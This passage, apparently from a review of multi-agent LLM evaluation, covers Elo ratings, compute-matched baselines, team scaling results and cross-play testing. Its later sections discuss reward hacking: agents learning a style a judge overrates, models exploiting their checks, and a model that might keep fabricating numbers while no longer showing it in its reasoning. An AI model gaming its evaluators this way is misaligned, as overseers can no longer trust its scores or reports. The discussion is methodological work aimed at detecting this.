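These leads put the bot 82 points above the 9-billion-weight team, so Elo predicts that the bot would win 62% of their battles. Grabner does not report that match, and the prediction could be wrong because the formula assumes that a player is equally strong against every opponent, whereas some strategies work only against certain opponents.

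A rating therefore depends on the pool of opponents. In the social games described earlier, He and colleagues' trained model raised its win rate on the hidden team from 52% to 74% against Gemma, a gain of about 168 Elo points, but its win rate against Qwen3.8 did not change. The measured improvement would be large in a pool of models like Gemma and zero in a pool of models like Qwen3.8. Ratings from pools with no players in common can't be compared, because adding 500 points to everyone in one pool would not change the win rates predicted within that pool.

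A high rating means that an agent beats the opponents it has met, but it doesn't measure how honestly the agent played or how much computation it used. The free-talking Pokémon partners used 978,000 prompt tokens per battle, compared with 450,000 for the single model controlling both. Grabner thinks the conversation itself caused the gain, but the single model might also have won more often with twice the tokens.

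### Does a team beat one model with the same budget?

Whether a team outperforms a single agent on the same budget depends partly on what "the same budget" means. Suppose five agents work for an hour and use 100,000 tokens each. A single agent given equal time uses only 100,000 tokens, which favours the team. With equal tokens it gets 500,000, but it may need five hours. Avalon-M1's team had only a small lead over independent copies of the model but finished in little more than half the time, so a customer who needs results quickly might still prefer the team.

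Comparing a team of agents with a best-of-N baseline avoids much of the problem of unequal time and token budgets. Best-of-N runs N independent agents and keeps the best result, so five agents can run for the same hour as the team and use the same total number of tokens. The comparison is fair only if there is a way to identify the best result in actual use. For questions with short answers, a majority vote can be used instead of selecting the best result.

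*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison might match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and tool calls. Showing that a team is better requires a baseline that uses at least as much of the chosen resources as the team does. A baseline that uses no more than the team is enough to show that the team isn't better.

Many published gains from teams disappear when the team is compared with repeated sampling from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model and a repeated-sampling result was also available. In 53 of them, the team did no better than repeated sampling. In a 2025 study by Choi et al., for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. The vote used the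 debaters' first answers, so the rest of the debate used more compute and made the result worse. Six of the nine studies were designed to test claims about teams sceptically, so these figures do not measure how often teams fail in general.

Debate also uses more tokens than you would expect from the number of agents, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. They got 56.7% of questions right, while a vote among 16 answers got 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the extra tokens brought no clear benefit.

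#### When working together helps

When every agent has the same information, discussion cannot add any, though it may help a model use what it has. Agents that hold different facts may need to share them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that when the evidence was split among five agents, debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about as many tokens. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one model with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The small model pooled facts very poorly, so debate's lead over the vote is weak evidence of how useful its messages were.

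The evidence for teams is stronger on long tasks where a program can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips. It compared the best result from 100 agents working separately with the best result from ten teams of ten. The teams had no manager and shared notes in a forum. They did better on 10 of 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher.

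The benefit of keeping the best of N results depends on both the average result and how much results vary:

expected best = mean + standard deviation × a

Here a is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 1.54 for ten. For a task that involved classifying items in a network, the formula gives:

| How the 100 agents work | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected best |
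|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 |

The separate agents get more chances at a lucky result, but the teams start from a much higher average. The teams' predicted lead is about 13%, and the measured lead was 17%. A single team of 100 gets only one chance. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%.

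This comparison matches hours of work, not tokens. Each task also had only 10 or 11 team runs, so the best of ten teams is close to a single observation. Team design also mattered. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other, the teams did worse than separate agents on all three tasks shown.

Other results also vary widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams' performance relative to a single agent ranged from +80.8% on financial reasoning that agents could divide to −70.0% on planning that had to happen in sequence. It also finds that teams help less as the single agent gets stronger. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, put the point where teams stopped helping in that work at about 45% single-agent accuracy. They then compared a single agent with a centralised team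 on airline, retail and telecom customer service, with equal limits on the tokens agents wrote, and recommend the single agent as the default.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) finds that teams of small models can beat much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools. This comparison helps a developer choose between the two systems, but it does not show that the small models gained more from cooperating than they would have from extra attempts.

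#### When training a team takes fewer examples

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, 2026) examines whether several agents learn faster than one by deriving bounds on how many examples each approach needs. The analysis assumes that each agent has its own weights and writes one part of the answer, and that the total reward is the average of the rewards for the parts.

If the parts are independent and equally hard, K agents need roughly 1/K as many examples as one agent that learns everything. If later parts depend on earlier ones, the ratio is at most about:

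K² × (all the agents' trainable weights ÷ the single agent's trainable weights)

Four agents with a quarter of the weights each would have an upper limit on the number of examples needed that is 16 times the single agent's. This is only an upper limit, so the team may not need 16 times as many examples. In Su and Wu's experiments with school mathematics, separate agents learned faster when each answered its own question, while a single agent learned faster when the team split one problem into thinking and solving.

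Forcing a connected task into independent parts makes the reward less accurate. If the team must come within 0.10 of the best possible reward, an error of up to 0.03 in the divided reward raises the upper bound on the number of examples needed about sixfold, and an error of up to 0.05 removes the guarantee. The theory also does not apply directly to teams like Avalon-M1, whose agents share one set of weights.

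### Tests with unfamiliar partners

A team can score well because its members have learned each other's habits. To test for this, researchers can train several teams separately, swap their members and compare the scores. Suppose two teams each succeed 90% of the time, but mixed teams succeed only 40% of the time. Each team has probably learned a private convention, like the Hanabi codes described earlier. If the second team had succeeded only 45% of the time before the swap, the low mixed score might instead reflect its weaker members.

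Testing agents with unfamiliar partners can also reveal weaknesses that testing them with copies of themselves would miss. For example, greedy partners exploited the agents that Piche and colleagues had trained on summed payoffs.

Changing one team member can reverse which way of working is best. In *TeamGym*, Qwen3 teams did better when agents spoke in turn than when they all answered at once, as long as the same Qwen3 model made the final decision. When GPT-5.5 made the decision, answering at once did best. Reading earlier messages helped agents combine facts but also let them pick up each other's mistakes. GPT-5.5 gained less from having the facts already combined.

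*TeamGym* also trained agents on finance problems, mostly in small groups, then tested them on new problems with four agents each. The average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, so the training helped in larger teams on one of the two sources of problems. But the agents still talked only to copies of the same model, under the same turn-taking rules, so the result does not show how they would work with people or another company's agents.

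### Keeping the test separate from the reward

If the same judge supplies the reward and the test score, a model can improve on both by learning what the judge rates highly. In *TeamGym*, GPT-5.5 scored the trained agents during both training and testing. Testing on new finance problems rules out simple memorisation, but the agents could still have learned a style that GPT-5.5 overrates. Having experts or a different judge score the same decisions would help show whether the decisions themselves improved.

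New tasks are as important as a new judge. Training a coordinator and its agents together, which barely improved decisions on the merger problems, raised their score on contract problems from 12.0% to 22.4%, but the researchers had also used the contract problems to choose which version of the model to keep. A test can therefore influence the result even if its scores never enter the reward. Publishing a test can also weaken it, as Fable 5.2's memory of the Vending-Bench paper shows.

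If a check is better than the current reward and takes few resources to run, it is often right to use it as the reward, but the developer then needs another way to find out whether the model has learned to exploit it. A check that takes more resources, such as expert review, may be more useful on a small sample that is never used in training.

A model may fail a very different test for reasons unrelated to its reward. To find the cause, developers can change the judge, the tasks, and the partners one at a time. If the score falls only when the judge changes, the reward is probably the problem. If it falls only with new partners, the agents may have learned a private convention.

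Measures of conduct need the same protection. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This test works reasonably well for models not trained on the count. A model trained to lower the count might become more honest, or it might still make numbers up but stop saying so in its reasoning.
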